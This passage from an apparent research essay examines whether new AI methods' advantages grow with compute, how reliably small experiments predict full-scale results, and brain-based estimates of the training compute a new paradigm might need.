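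### Evidence that slopes stay the same

Before the transformer became popular, the best evidence suggested that a new network design did not change the slope of the scaling curve. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used roughly 50 years of GPU time to test models for translation, language, images and speech. They trained each design on larger and larger portions of a dataset and increased the model's size to match.

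In language modeling, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks both had slopes within 1% of 0.066. Recurrent highway networks also read text in order, but use several processing steps for each word. LSTMs with four layers did slightly worse than those with two, but as data grew, both improved at the same rate. In speech recognition, a design based on attention and an older one without it both had a slope of about 0.30. Changing the optimizer in a language model that predicts one character at a time lowered the error by about 5% but left the slope almost unchanged.

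These results contradict the LSTM-to-transformer comparison less directly than they seem to. Hestness and colleagues measured improvement as data grew, whereas f(C) depends on improvement as compute grows. They also tested no transformers, and both of their word-level designs were recurrent. Variations on a recurrent network may share one slope while a different kind of network has another. A 2021 speech study, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs.

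Beck and colleagues ran a more recent and much larger test with xLSTM. It had a lower loss than the dense transformer throughout, but the slopes were almost equal. With 22 training tokens per parameter, the transformer's slope was 0.050 and xLSTM's was 0.047. With 220, they were 0.048 and 0.047. If the transformer's slope really is steeper, xLSTM's gain would shrink by 5% to 14% with every tenfold increase in compute, but the differences are small enough that a constant gain is the safer reading. These slopes aren't comparable with the 0.093 and 0.067 above because they describe the whole loss, including the part no model can remove.

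xLSTM's advantage does grow with the length of the text. Beck and colleagues repeated some experiments with passages of 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. As passages got longer, attention took up more of the transformer's compute, and the best transformer for a given budget became smaller. The best xLSTM stayed about the same size. A developer who needs long texts could therefore get a growing benefit from xLSTM even if its slope never beats the transformer's.

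The xLSTM result also makes it less likely that the old LSTM fell behind simply because it was recurrent. xLSTM is recurrent too, yet it keeps up with transformers at budgets hundreds of thousands of times larger than those in the LSTM comparison. The problem may have been specific features of the older design, or the way researchers trained it.

### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts is probably the strongest recent example of a gain that grows with compute. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and measured how much compute a dense model needed to match each design. The gain rose as models used a smaller fraction of their experts for each token. For a given design, it also rose with training compute, following a power law.

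From these results they predicted that a design using about 3% of its experts per token would have a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP. They tested this with a mixture-of-experts model that has 17.5 billion parameters but uses 0.85 billion for each token. After training on a trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text. By the 6ND rule, the mixture-of-experts model took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP and the dense model about 3.7 × 10²². This supports the predicted size of the gain at one scale, but testing whether the gain keeps growing would take several such pairs at different compute budgets.

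Forethought cites another study that found a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP, and that gain also grew with compute. If either result is right, the factor of 2 in the reconstruction is too low, and scale-dependent changes account for even more of the progress. The two results are hard to reconcile, though, because the larger gain comes from the smaller compute budget. Differences in the designs and in the dense models used for comparison probably explain part of the gap.

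A theoretical argument also supports a constant gain. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents for mixture-of-experts models as for dense ones, if model size means the parameters used for each token. Adding experts mainly changes the constants. A company could still see its gain grow by using more experts, and a smaller share of them per token, in each larger model. But this doesn't explain why Tian and colleagues found that the gain grew with the design held fixed. The measurements seem more informative than the theory here, at least within the range of budgets they cover.

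Mixture of experts took a long time to come into general use. An advantage that grows with scale can't explain most of that delay, because the Switch models of 2021 already trained several times faster than ordinary transformers.

### What a growing gain does to the delay

When a method's gain grows with compute, part of the deployment delay can be a wait for compute budgets to grow. In the worked example, one method needs twice the compute of its rival at 10¹⁸ FLOP. If someone discovers it when leading training runs are that size, and budgets then grow 4.1-fold a year, it breaks even after about two and a half years and needs half its rival's compute after about five. The method itself would not have to improve during that time, but its discoverers would have to keep it from being abandoned while other researchers had reasonable grounds for ignoring it.

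Chinchilla scaling fits this pattern fairly well. Correcting the balance between model size and training data gave almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP but a gain of roughly a factor of 3 at 10²² FLOP.

The transformer fits it less well. The fitted lines for the LSTM and the modern transformer cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, which one modern chip can perform in a fraction of a second. This is below the range of the fit, but it suggests that the transformer was already ahead at any compute budget researchers cared about in 2017. ChatGPT still became possible only with more compute, because a small transformer is a poor chatbot even if it is much better than a small LSTM. f(C) compares two methods, so it can't show when either becomes good enough to sell.

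Some methods may do almost nothing below a certain scale. Epoch AI suggests that a model as small as GPT-2 would probably have gained little from training on human feedback or training to reason. Forethought also expects the gain from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to grow with scale, but notes that nobody has measured how it changes with compute. The gain is also hard to define when no amount of that training would make the small model useful.

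The wait for larger budgets mostly affects methods that researchers discover early. Leading companies now train with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so if someone discovered the method from the worked example today, a company could use it at 10²⁴ FLOP immediately and need an eighth of the compute. The remaining obstacle would be deciding to pay for a large test after disappointing small ones. Forethought similarly argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, which would be hard to miss. A method discovered later, when companies have more compute, could therefore take much less time to deploy.

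## Can small experiments show which methods will work at full size?

Small experiments rule out most weak ideas using little compute, and they usually show which of two similar methods is better. They are much less reliable when a method's advantage changes with scale, or when nobody yet knows how to adjust its settings for larger models. A new paradigm could well have both problems, so a laboratory might abandon it too early or take a long time to find out whether it works.

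### From a ladder of small runs to a large one

Laboratories usually test an idea on a ladder of models, each larger than the last. They train the old and new methods at each size, adjust settings such as the learning rate as the models grow, and fit a curve to each method's results. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a simple formula:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

L is again the loss, C the training compute and E the floor. Because A, α and E are all unknown, the laboratory must train models of at least three sizes to fit the curve. A second, S-shaped curve converts the predicted loss into a benchmark score. The laboratory then extends both methods' curves to the compute of the full training run. If the new method is predicted to do better, the laboratory trains a larger model to check the prediction. Another approach, which uses less compute, is to compare the methods at one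 small size and assume that the better one will also be better at full size.

Small experiments can predict full-size performance very accurately. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) cite developers who predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of its compute. But they also cite predictions that failed after developers changed the training data or other settings. In their view, small runs alone can't show whether a result will hold at a larger scale, so someone eventually has to pay for a larger run. If an ability appears only in models above a certain size, smaller models provide no information about it.

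### A small test that picks the wrong method

Suppose a laboratory compares an old method, A, with a new one, B. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers A's reducible loss by 20% and B's by 25%, but B's loss is higher at small scale.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, method A | Reducible loss, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.64 | 0.68 |
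| 10²¹ | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 10²² | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The curves cross at about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A laboratory that compares the methods only at 10²⁰ FLOP will choose A, however often it repeats the test. At 10²⁴ FLOP, A would need about eight times as much compute to match B.

Fitting curves to the first three rows should show that B is improving faster, but small errors in the results can change which method looks better at full size. If A's loss at 10²⁰ FLOP is 0.03 too low and B's is 0.03 too high, curves through the first and third results put A slightly ahead at 10²⁴. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, the first three tests cost about $250 per method and the full run about $2.2 million.

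In practice, the ranking of two methods can reverse as models grow, sometimes over a very short range of sizes. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) is a study of how often to repeat a small training set. Models with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions of Wikipedia-derived text than with 24, while models with 80 million parameters did better with 24, by a margin of 0.139 in loss.

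### How often small tests choose correctly

Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, with sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, to test how well comparing small models predicts which of two datasets is better for the largest ones. Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset about 80% of the time, with roughly 2% of the compute of the largest models. None of the eight curve-fitting methods they tried was more accurate for the same compute. Errors in the fits may have canceled out the benefit of using the trend across model sizes.

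The choice of measurement also affects how well small experiments predict larger ones. A small model may keep answering a benchmark question wrongly even as better training data raises the probability it assigns to the right answer. By measuring that probability, Magnusson and colleagues could predict the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, using only 0.01% of the larger models' compute. However, their largest models took only about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so their results would not show whether the ranking of datasets changes at higher budgets.

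In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that lowering the small model's learning rate makes such tests more reliable, with little extra compute. They ranked 23 datasets with a 125-million-parameter model, then compared the ranking with that of a billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset. At the usual learning rate, the two rankings differed greatly, and a slight increase in the rate reversed the order of two versions of the same dataset. With a learning rate 30 times lower, the rank correlation rose above 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. With such small steps, the result depends mainly on whether the data moves the model in a useful direction, and much less on whether the step size suits the dataset.

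Companies can save a lot of compute by testing changes on smaller versions of a model first. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) reports savings of 79% to 88% for recommendation models, which predict what users will click on or buy. For the larger of the two models in the study, small versions alone didn't predict clicks accurately enough, and fitting a curve reduced the error by 57% to 67%.

### Does Muon lose its advantage in larger models?

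Research on optimizers shows how easily tuning can decide the result of a test. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers, including Muon, with the widely used AdamW. Earlier papers had reported that several of them made training twice as fast as AdamW did. Part of the reason was that AdamW had been poorly tuned. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW itself twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model.

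Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time on models with 130 to 520 million parameters. They worked out which settings needed to change with scale, then used fitted formulas to choose those settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest group of optimizers, which includes Muon, was up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at the smallest size but only 1.1 times as fast at the largest. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

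Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues got a different result from a similar setup in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025). They derived a rule for how each optimizer's learning rate should change as a model gets wider. They reduced weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks parameters during training, in proportion to width. With both adjustments, Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers left the settings fixed, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

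Such disagreements are likely because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Qiu and colleagues note that loss may be proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in the estimated compute. By the same rule, a 1.4-fold speedup lowers the loss by only about 1.7%. In one example from Wen and colleagues, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch size lowered AdamW's loss by 1%.

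Qiu and colleagues' result seems the better guide to what Muon can do. Wen and colleagues checked their formulas with a full round of tuning at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW, so their settings for Muon may have been further from the best. Neither group tested models close to the size of Kimi K2, and measuring Muon's speedup at that size would require training K2 again with AdamW.

Although these optimizers leave the rest of the transformer unchanged, researchers still needed new rules to compare them fairly. Developers of a new paradigm would have to find such rules before they could trust their own series of progressively larger tests.

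### When unfiltered data becomes better

Data filtering is a clearer example of crossing curves. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on the full sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text many times if necessary. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but with enough compute it gave the best results for models with at least 330 million parameters. A 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to benefit from the unfiltered text.

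Low-quality text still contains useful information, and a large enough model can apparently learn from it without getting worse at predicting good text. Filtered text also runs out sooner, so the model has to be trained on the same passages again. An ordinary small test would miss this effect, because a short run on a large dataset never uses up the filtered text. Mohri and colleagues found it by shrinking the dataset as well as the models.

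Their results don't mean that companies should stop filtering. A billion-parameter model had to read a 670-million-token sample about once, a 2-billion-token sample about three times and a 10-billion-token sample about ten times before the unfiltered text became better than a standard filtered version. Extending the trend to 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl suggests that unfiltered text would become better near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest existing pretraining runs. That prediction also relies on small experiments, since their largest sample was 1/24,000 of the full dataset.

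### Changes to the transformer

Most proposed changes to the transformer fail in independent tests, even at small scale. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) tried more than 40 changes on a model with about 220 million parameters and found that many gave no improvement. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tests 20 newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters and reaches a similar conclusion. Only two changes passed its strictest statistical test, and one of them then failed at 3 billion parameters, where training broke down in all three attempts. Small tests can therefore be good for rejecting weak ideas, but a change that passes one may still fail in a larger model.

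Some designs beat the ordinary transformer only in small models. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. At the second-smallest size, the Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, scored 66.2 on a language-understanding benchmark, compared with 65.3 for the ordinary transformer. At the largest size, it scored 78.3 and the ordinary transformer scored 81.5.

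Large tests can also give misleading results. The largest Switch Transformer in the same study did worse than the second-largest, and Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled it poorly. A laboratory that trusted this result might have rejected mixture of experts, the approach nearly all leading models now use.

### How much compute did successful methods take to develop?

Many important methods needed little compute for their first demonstration. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, a common NVIDIA chip for AI.

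The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, less than twice the compute of its larger model alone. DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 3,000 times as much. A quarter of the innovations took almost no training compute, often because they performed the same calculation more efficiently. Some of these still needed many chips. Researchers used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s to test one way of dividing training among chips.

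The compute used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost no training compute. Researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments, so this growth doesn't prove that good ideas are getting harder to test. The training compute of notable models grew faster, at roughly fourfold a year. If both trends continue, researchers will have to extrapolate further from their first experiments to a full training run.

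Barnett's figures leave out failed ideas, unpublished trials and much of the later work needed to confirm that a method still helps in large models. They therefore measure the compute needed to make a method look promising, which can be far less than a company needs to become confident enough to use it.

Experiments cost a lot in total, even though individual tests can be cheap. This is one reason final training runs took less than a quarter of research compute spending at all three companies in Denain and Wu's estimates. A company that copies proven methods should need fewer experiments, which would explain why final runs took a larger share of spending at MiniMax than at OpenAI, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

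### Do larger budgets make good methods easier to notice?

If a method's gain grows with scale, researchers should notice it more easily as budgets increase, as Forethought's example of a badly built transformer suggests. They would also need less skill at guessing which ideas are promising.

If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, a 1.2-fold gain in compute efficiency lowers loss by 0.9%, a 10-fold gain by 11% and a 100-fold gain by 21%. Poor tuning that doubles the compute a method needs would hide a 1.4-fold gain, but it would only reduce a 100-fold gain to a 50-fold one.

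The researcher Tom Davidson is more optimistic about small experiments. According to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), he argues that researchers can extrapolate from them, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organizations can afford the largest runs. If small tests already reveal most good methods, larger budgets do less to help researchers find them. Josephson replies that leading laboratories now call experiments "small" even when they use dozens or hundreds of H100s. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 200 of these chips perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a week, a tenth of GPT-3's training compute.

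Josephson thinks the largest advances often provide little or no benefit at small scale. One of his examples, multi-query attention, reduces the memory that attention uses, which hardly mattered in the small models of 2019 but became valuable as models grew. A test that only compares training loss could miss that benefit at any model size. The transformer is a poor example of Josephson's claim, because in 2017 it was already ahead in experiments that used little compute.

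Leading laboratories can now afford to test many ideas at sizes where a growing advantage should be visible. Method B from the earlier example would already be ahead in a 10²² FLOP experiment, which costs about $22,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, excluding final training runs, would pay for about 20,000 such experiments. Budgets have grown since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the annual growth in compute spending at threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic.

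This makes Forethought's argument fairly persuasive for methods that fit existing software and have a rapidly growing gain. It doesn't apply to methods whose gain shrinks or stays constant, as Muon's may. Developers can also notice a gain and still take a long time to deploy the method, as they did with mixture of experts. For a new paradigm, cheap chip time would help only once its developers had suitable data and knew how to adjust its settings as models grew.

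## Would a new paradigm need as much compute as transformers?

A mature successor to the transformer could well need less training compute than GPT-4 did, judging by what the human brain achieves. How much less is very uncertain, since estimates for a human-level system differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Most of these estimates describe a finished method, and the first working version would probably need far more compute than later ones.

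### The compute of a childhood

Most estimates start with the human brain because it is the only known system that has learned the full range of human skills from scratch. They multiply the FLOP per second that a computer would need to match a brain by the number of seconds in a childhood.

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates the first number partly by counting signals. Neurons send electrical spikes to each other through connections called synapses. Carlsmith puts the number of synapses at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ and the average rate at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He also considered three other methods and consulted more than 30 experts. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he worked for, he writes that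 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough.

Twenty years last about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds.

| FLOP per second to match a brain | FLOP over 20 years | Compared with GPT-4's training (2 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 1/3,200 |
| 10¹⁴ | 6.3 × 10²² | 1/320 |
| 10¹⁵ | 6.3 × 10²³ | 1/32 |
| 10¹⁶ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/3 |
| 10¹⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 3 times as much |

The estimate in the middle row is close to Chinchilla's training compute, 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla was far less capable than an adult, so if that estimate is right, a learning method can achieve much more with the same amount of compute. But the table's estimates span a factor of 10,000, and by the highest one, a childhood takes more compute than training GPT-4 did. The table also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's starting design over hundreds of millions of years.

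### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She compared several starting points, which she called biological anchors. The lifetime anchor is essentially the calculation above. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of humanity's ancestors, back to the first animals with neurons. It comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, some 17 orders of magnitude more than the estimate for a childhood.

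Cotra put most weight on anchors between these extremes. For these, she assumed that the AI would need roughly as much compute to run as a brain, and used results from machine learning to estimate how many examples a network of that size needs in training. The total training compute depends heavily on the length of each example. Suppose a model uses 10¹⁵ FLOP for each second of experience and needs 10¹³ examples. Training would take 10²⁸ FLOP if each example lasted a second, and 3.6 × 10³¹ if each lasted an hour. Learning to run a company could take far more, if months have to pass before anyone knows whether a decision was good.

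The lifetime anchor got only 5% of the weight because the training methods of 2020 seemed much less efficient than the brain. That low weight makes sense for a forecast about improved versions of existing methods, but it is less useful for a new paradigm, which might be important because it removes that inefficiency.

### Does an algorithm have to match the brain's costs?

The amount of computation the brain does is enough for one particular algorithm running on neurons. A different algorithm running on silicon chips could need much less or much more.

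*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) describes two opposing views. One is that AI should eventually be far more efficient than the brain, because evolution barely selected for skills such as programming and inventing technology. The other is that AI will stay less efficient for a long time, because evolution gave the brain a lot of finely tuned machinery that programmers will struggle to copy.

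Estimates of how much compute human-level AI would need vary widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has said he wouldn't be surprised if a home computer from 1995 could run one, once people had spent a century or more improving the software. When Byrnes was writing, the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, was that a human-level AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, even five years after its first demonstration. That is more than Carlsmith's highest figure for the brain.

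Byrnes is between the two views. He thinks the brain spends perhaps half its computation on things an AI wouldn't need, such as the sense of smell, and that a small team could reproduce the brain's fine-tuning by trial and error. He is less sure how well the brain's algorithm would suit silicon. Neurons send signals very slowly, and he believes the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, exists largely to work around that. A chip wouldn't need the workaround, but operations that are easy for neurons might be hard on a chip.

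### Why Byrnes expects a thousandfold saving

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that someone will train a human-level system from scratch with a thousandth of the compute used to train the language models of 2022. He uses GPT-4 as the example, so that means 2 × 10²² FLOP. He doesn't defend the guess there, but the 2023 post contains much of his reasoning.

He first narrows Carlsmith's range. He thinks the figure of 10¹⁵ synapses comes from generous rounding and from assuming that every neuron is as densely connected as those in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He also prefers the lower spike rate. One FLOP per signal seems enough to him because, on one plausible account, neurons' branches do little more than simple logical operations. These changes give him a ceiling of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

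He then argues that programmers who understood the brain's method could implement it directly, which should take much less compute than simulating neurons. He suggests perhaps a hundred times less, but doesn't justify the number. Software imitations of the Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, illustrate the idea. One programmer's exact imitation struggled to run at full speed on a PC with about 1,000 times the console's clock speed. In the 1990s, less exact imitations had run most of the same games on PCs with about eight times the console's clock speed.

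From this he concluded, with 75% confidence, that one RTX 4090 could run, at human speed, an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card that performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. He allowed about three years for researchers to improve the method after it became widely known. The 75% applies only to running a trained system, not to his claim about training.

For training, Byrnes compares a person's childhood with adult work. Twenty years of growing up takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of work. A similar ratio for language models is several hundred million, a figure he takes from another researcher's extrapolation. He admits he has no good explanation for the difference.

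One possible explanation is that brains get very little training for their size. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter, the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter calls for 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI hardware, estimates that people think at about 10 tokens per second. At that rate, a brain would need more than six million years to process that many tokens. If this explains the low ratio, developers of a brain-like AI would have good reason to train it for much longer than a childhood, and the savings in training compute would shrink. Byrnes thinks this is at most part of the explanation, because he doubts that Chinchilla's scaling law applies to the cortex.

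### Checking the arithmetic

Ten H100 chips, each running at 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, together perform 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. They would finish 2 × 10²² FLOP in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $28,000. At the 25% efficiency assumed earlier for H800s, it would take about three months. A university department could afford the run at either efficiency.

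Byrnes expects training to be faster than this. He writes that it might take a couple of weeks on something like ten H100s, or many months on a single gaming card. These two descriptions imply different amounts of compute. In the table, efficiency is assumed to be 40% throughout, and "many months" is taken to mean a year.

| Byrnes's description | Implied compute (FLOP) | The same compute spread over 20 years (FLOP per second) |
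|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times less than GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| Two weeks on ten H100s | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 7.7 × 10¹² |
| A year on one RTX 4090 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10¹² |

The three versions differ by a factor of 19. A run of 2 × 10²² FLOP would take 19 years on one RTX 4090, so a single gaming card would be enough only if the saving is much larger than a thousandfold. The last two rows are also below Carlsmith's range. Reaching them would require either large savings from implementing the brain's method directly or much less experience than a person gets in 20 years.

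Fitting 20 years of experience into a two-week run also means learning about 500 times as fast as a person. Byrnes expects this speedup to come from faster processing, many parallel streams of experience, and less time spent on things that don't help an AI learn.

The estimate assumes that the cortex runs a fairly simple and uniform learning algorithm, and that researchers understand it well enough to implement it efficiently. It also assumes that the algorithm needs no more experience than a person does, can learn from many streams at once, and runs well on existing chips.

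The case for the first premise is the best developed. The instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome, and humans have used the same brain design for everything from farming to rocketry without evolving separately for each. This is decent evidence that a compact algorithm exists, but it tells us little about how much computation the algorithm needs, because a short program can run for a very long time.

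### Could memory be the real constraint?

Counting FLOP leaves out the work of moving data. In the brain, each synapse both stores information and takes part in the calculation, whereas a chip has to fetch stored numbers from memory. The RTX 4090 can read about 10¹² bytes per second from memory, roughly one for every 80 FLOP it can perform. An algorithm that needed a new byte for every operation would leave the card's arithmetic units idle almost all the time.

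Cannell considers this a serious obstacle. He estimates that a 30-year human "training run" involves 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes of memory traffic and the same number of FLOP. Byrnes reports that Cannell expects training to require around 1,000 GPUs because of memory rather than arithmetic.

Byrnes originally replied that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which an RTX 4090 could read through 100 times per second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. The card could read through 100 gigabytes only ten times per second, and that much data wouldn't fit in its own memory.

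His other correction, which matters more for training, is that he had confused the information a brain ends up using with the capacity it needs while learning. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, most of them wrong, until the evidence favors one. Training a compact system could therefore require a much larger one. Byrnes kept his overall conclusions, but both corrections make training on a single gaming card less plausible. They weaken the version with ten H100s less, since those chips have 800 gigabytes of memory in total and could process many streams of experience at once, using each number several times after fetching it.

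### Cannell's estimate

Cannell expects human-level AI to need about as much training compute as GPT-4, and superintelligence to need far more. He agrees with Byrnes that the basic algorithm of intelligence is simple. He thinks researchers worked out much of it in the 1990s but still lacked the enormous amount of compute needed for training. In his view, ability depends mainly on total training compute, as long as the design is flexible enough and learns correctly.

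Cannell estimates that the brain uses 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP over 30 years, or about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. GPT-4's training used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the top of his 30-year range. In 2023, he thought GPT-4 still lacked much of a human expert's ability to handle unfamiliar problems, so that much compute evidently wasn't sufficient by itself. He suggested memory traffic as one likely reason.

He also points out that a developer can divide the same compute between model size and data in very different ways. A lifetime of thought at 10 tokens per second is only about 10 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training a model with 10¹⁴ parameters on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as training a model with 10¹² parameters on a trillion tokens. A successor could therefore learn from as little data as a person does (see the next section) without using any less compute.

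Byrnes and Cannell both base their compute estimates on the brain, but the estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. Most of the gap comes from how much compute they think a good implementation could save, which nobody can measure until someone builds one. Cannell assumes less progress by future researchers, since his estimate doesn't require them to beat the lower half of his own range for the brain. But he also assumes that existing methods already use compute about as efficiently as possible, and the shift from LSTMs to transformers suggests that a different design can change that efficiency a great deal.

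### The first version would be less efficient

In his reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt argues that crude versions of a method come before efficient ones. His argument doesn't depend on how much compute a mature method would need. In his example, an early system needs 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, though it would already be better than people at some tasks.

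With Carlsmith's middle figure, that early system would take 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 30 times GPT-4's compute. The run would last almost ten months on 100,000 H800s at 25% efficiency. Even with Byrnes's ceiling of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run would still take a month on the same cluster. Only a few companies could train the system, and they would have a powerful one well before the method became cheap enough for a small group to use.

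Greenblatt also expects developers to combine an early version with existing techniques. They could have it learn from vast amounts of human text, even if a brain doesn't need to. This would use more compute but produce useful results sooner. Byrnes replies that making a brain-like learner imitate text would probably hinder it, because a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means instead of learning to repeat it.

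Byrnes thinks researchers will fix most of the inefficiency in a new method's first versions while the method still looks unimportant, because they wouldn't wait a year for a training run that a few months of programming could make much shorter. He adds that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones. A startup or university group that found a much better method might develop it on the chips it had, without first adapting it to the largest clusters.

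The transformer's own history gives some support to both views. The first version was already more efficient than its main rival, and the four later refinements Gundlach and colleagues tested together saved only a quarter of the compute in small models. But developers also improved the data, the balance between parameters and tokens, and much else. The gains Dwarkesh reports for 2019 to 2025 multiply to about 44-fold at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Ho and colleagues found that compute needs halved every eight months, which would give a gain of about 500-fold in six years, although part of that trend may come from the switch to transformers itself.

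A penalty of tens or hundreds of times therefore seems easier to justify than one of 1,000. If Byrnes is right that the mature method needs 2 × 10²² FLOP, a first version that needs 100 times as much would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than Kimi K2 took, and 2,000 H800s could do it in about seven weeks. Many more companies could afford such a run than could afford the largest ones, but it would be far beyond what a gaming card could do. The transformer may be a poor guide, though, because a brain-like method could depend on one missing insight that makes a much bigger difference than any refinement to the transformer did.

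### Proving an idea takes less compute than building the best system

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs the startup Safe Superintelligence, made this distinction in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom, needed only two GPUs. No experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, and Sutskever guesses that two modern ones could match those 64. He thinks researchers in the 1990s had good ideas that they couldn't demonstrate convincingly on the computers of the time, whereas researchers today are short of ideas.

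Patel objected that the transformer didn't become famous immediately. People built on it because it kept working as they used more compute. He asked how a company with 50 ideas could tell which was the next transformer without a leading lab's compute.

Sutskever answered that his company had raised $3 billion, and that larger rivals use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. At $2 per chip-hour and the efficiency assumed for H800s, a tenth of the $3 billion would pay for nearly seven training runs the size of GPT-4's. So his company's resources were modest only by the standards of the largest laboratories. He also has an obvious interest in arguing that a smaller company can compete.

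Sutskever's distinction still helps to reconcile Byrnes's and Greenblatt's views. A small group could show that a new method works without being able to train the strongest system that uses it, and Sutskever agrees that more compute helps to build the best system. He also says brain-based estimates might be too low because human neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

### Small models that beat large ones at puzzles

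Some recent designs use very little compute yet outperform much larger language models. The main test has been ARC-AGI-1, a set of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

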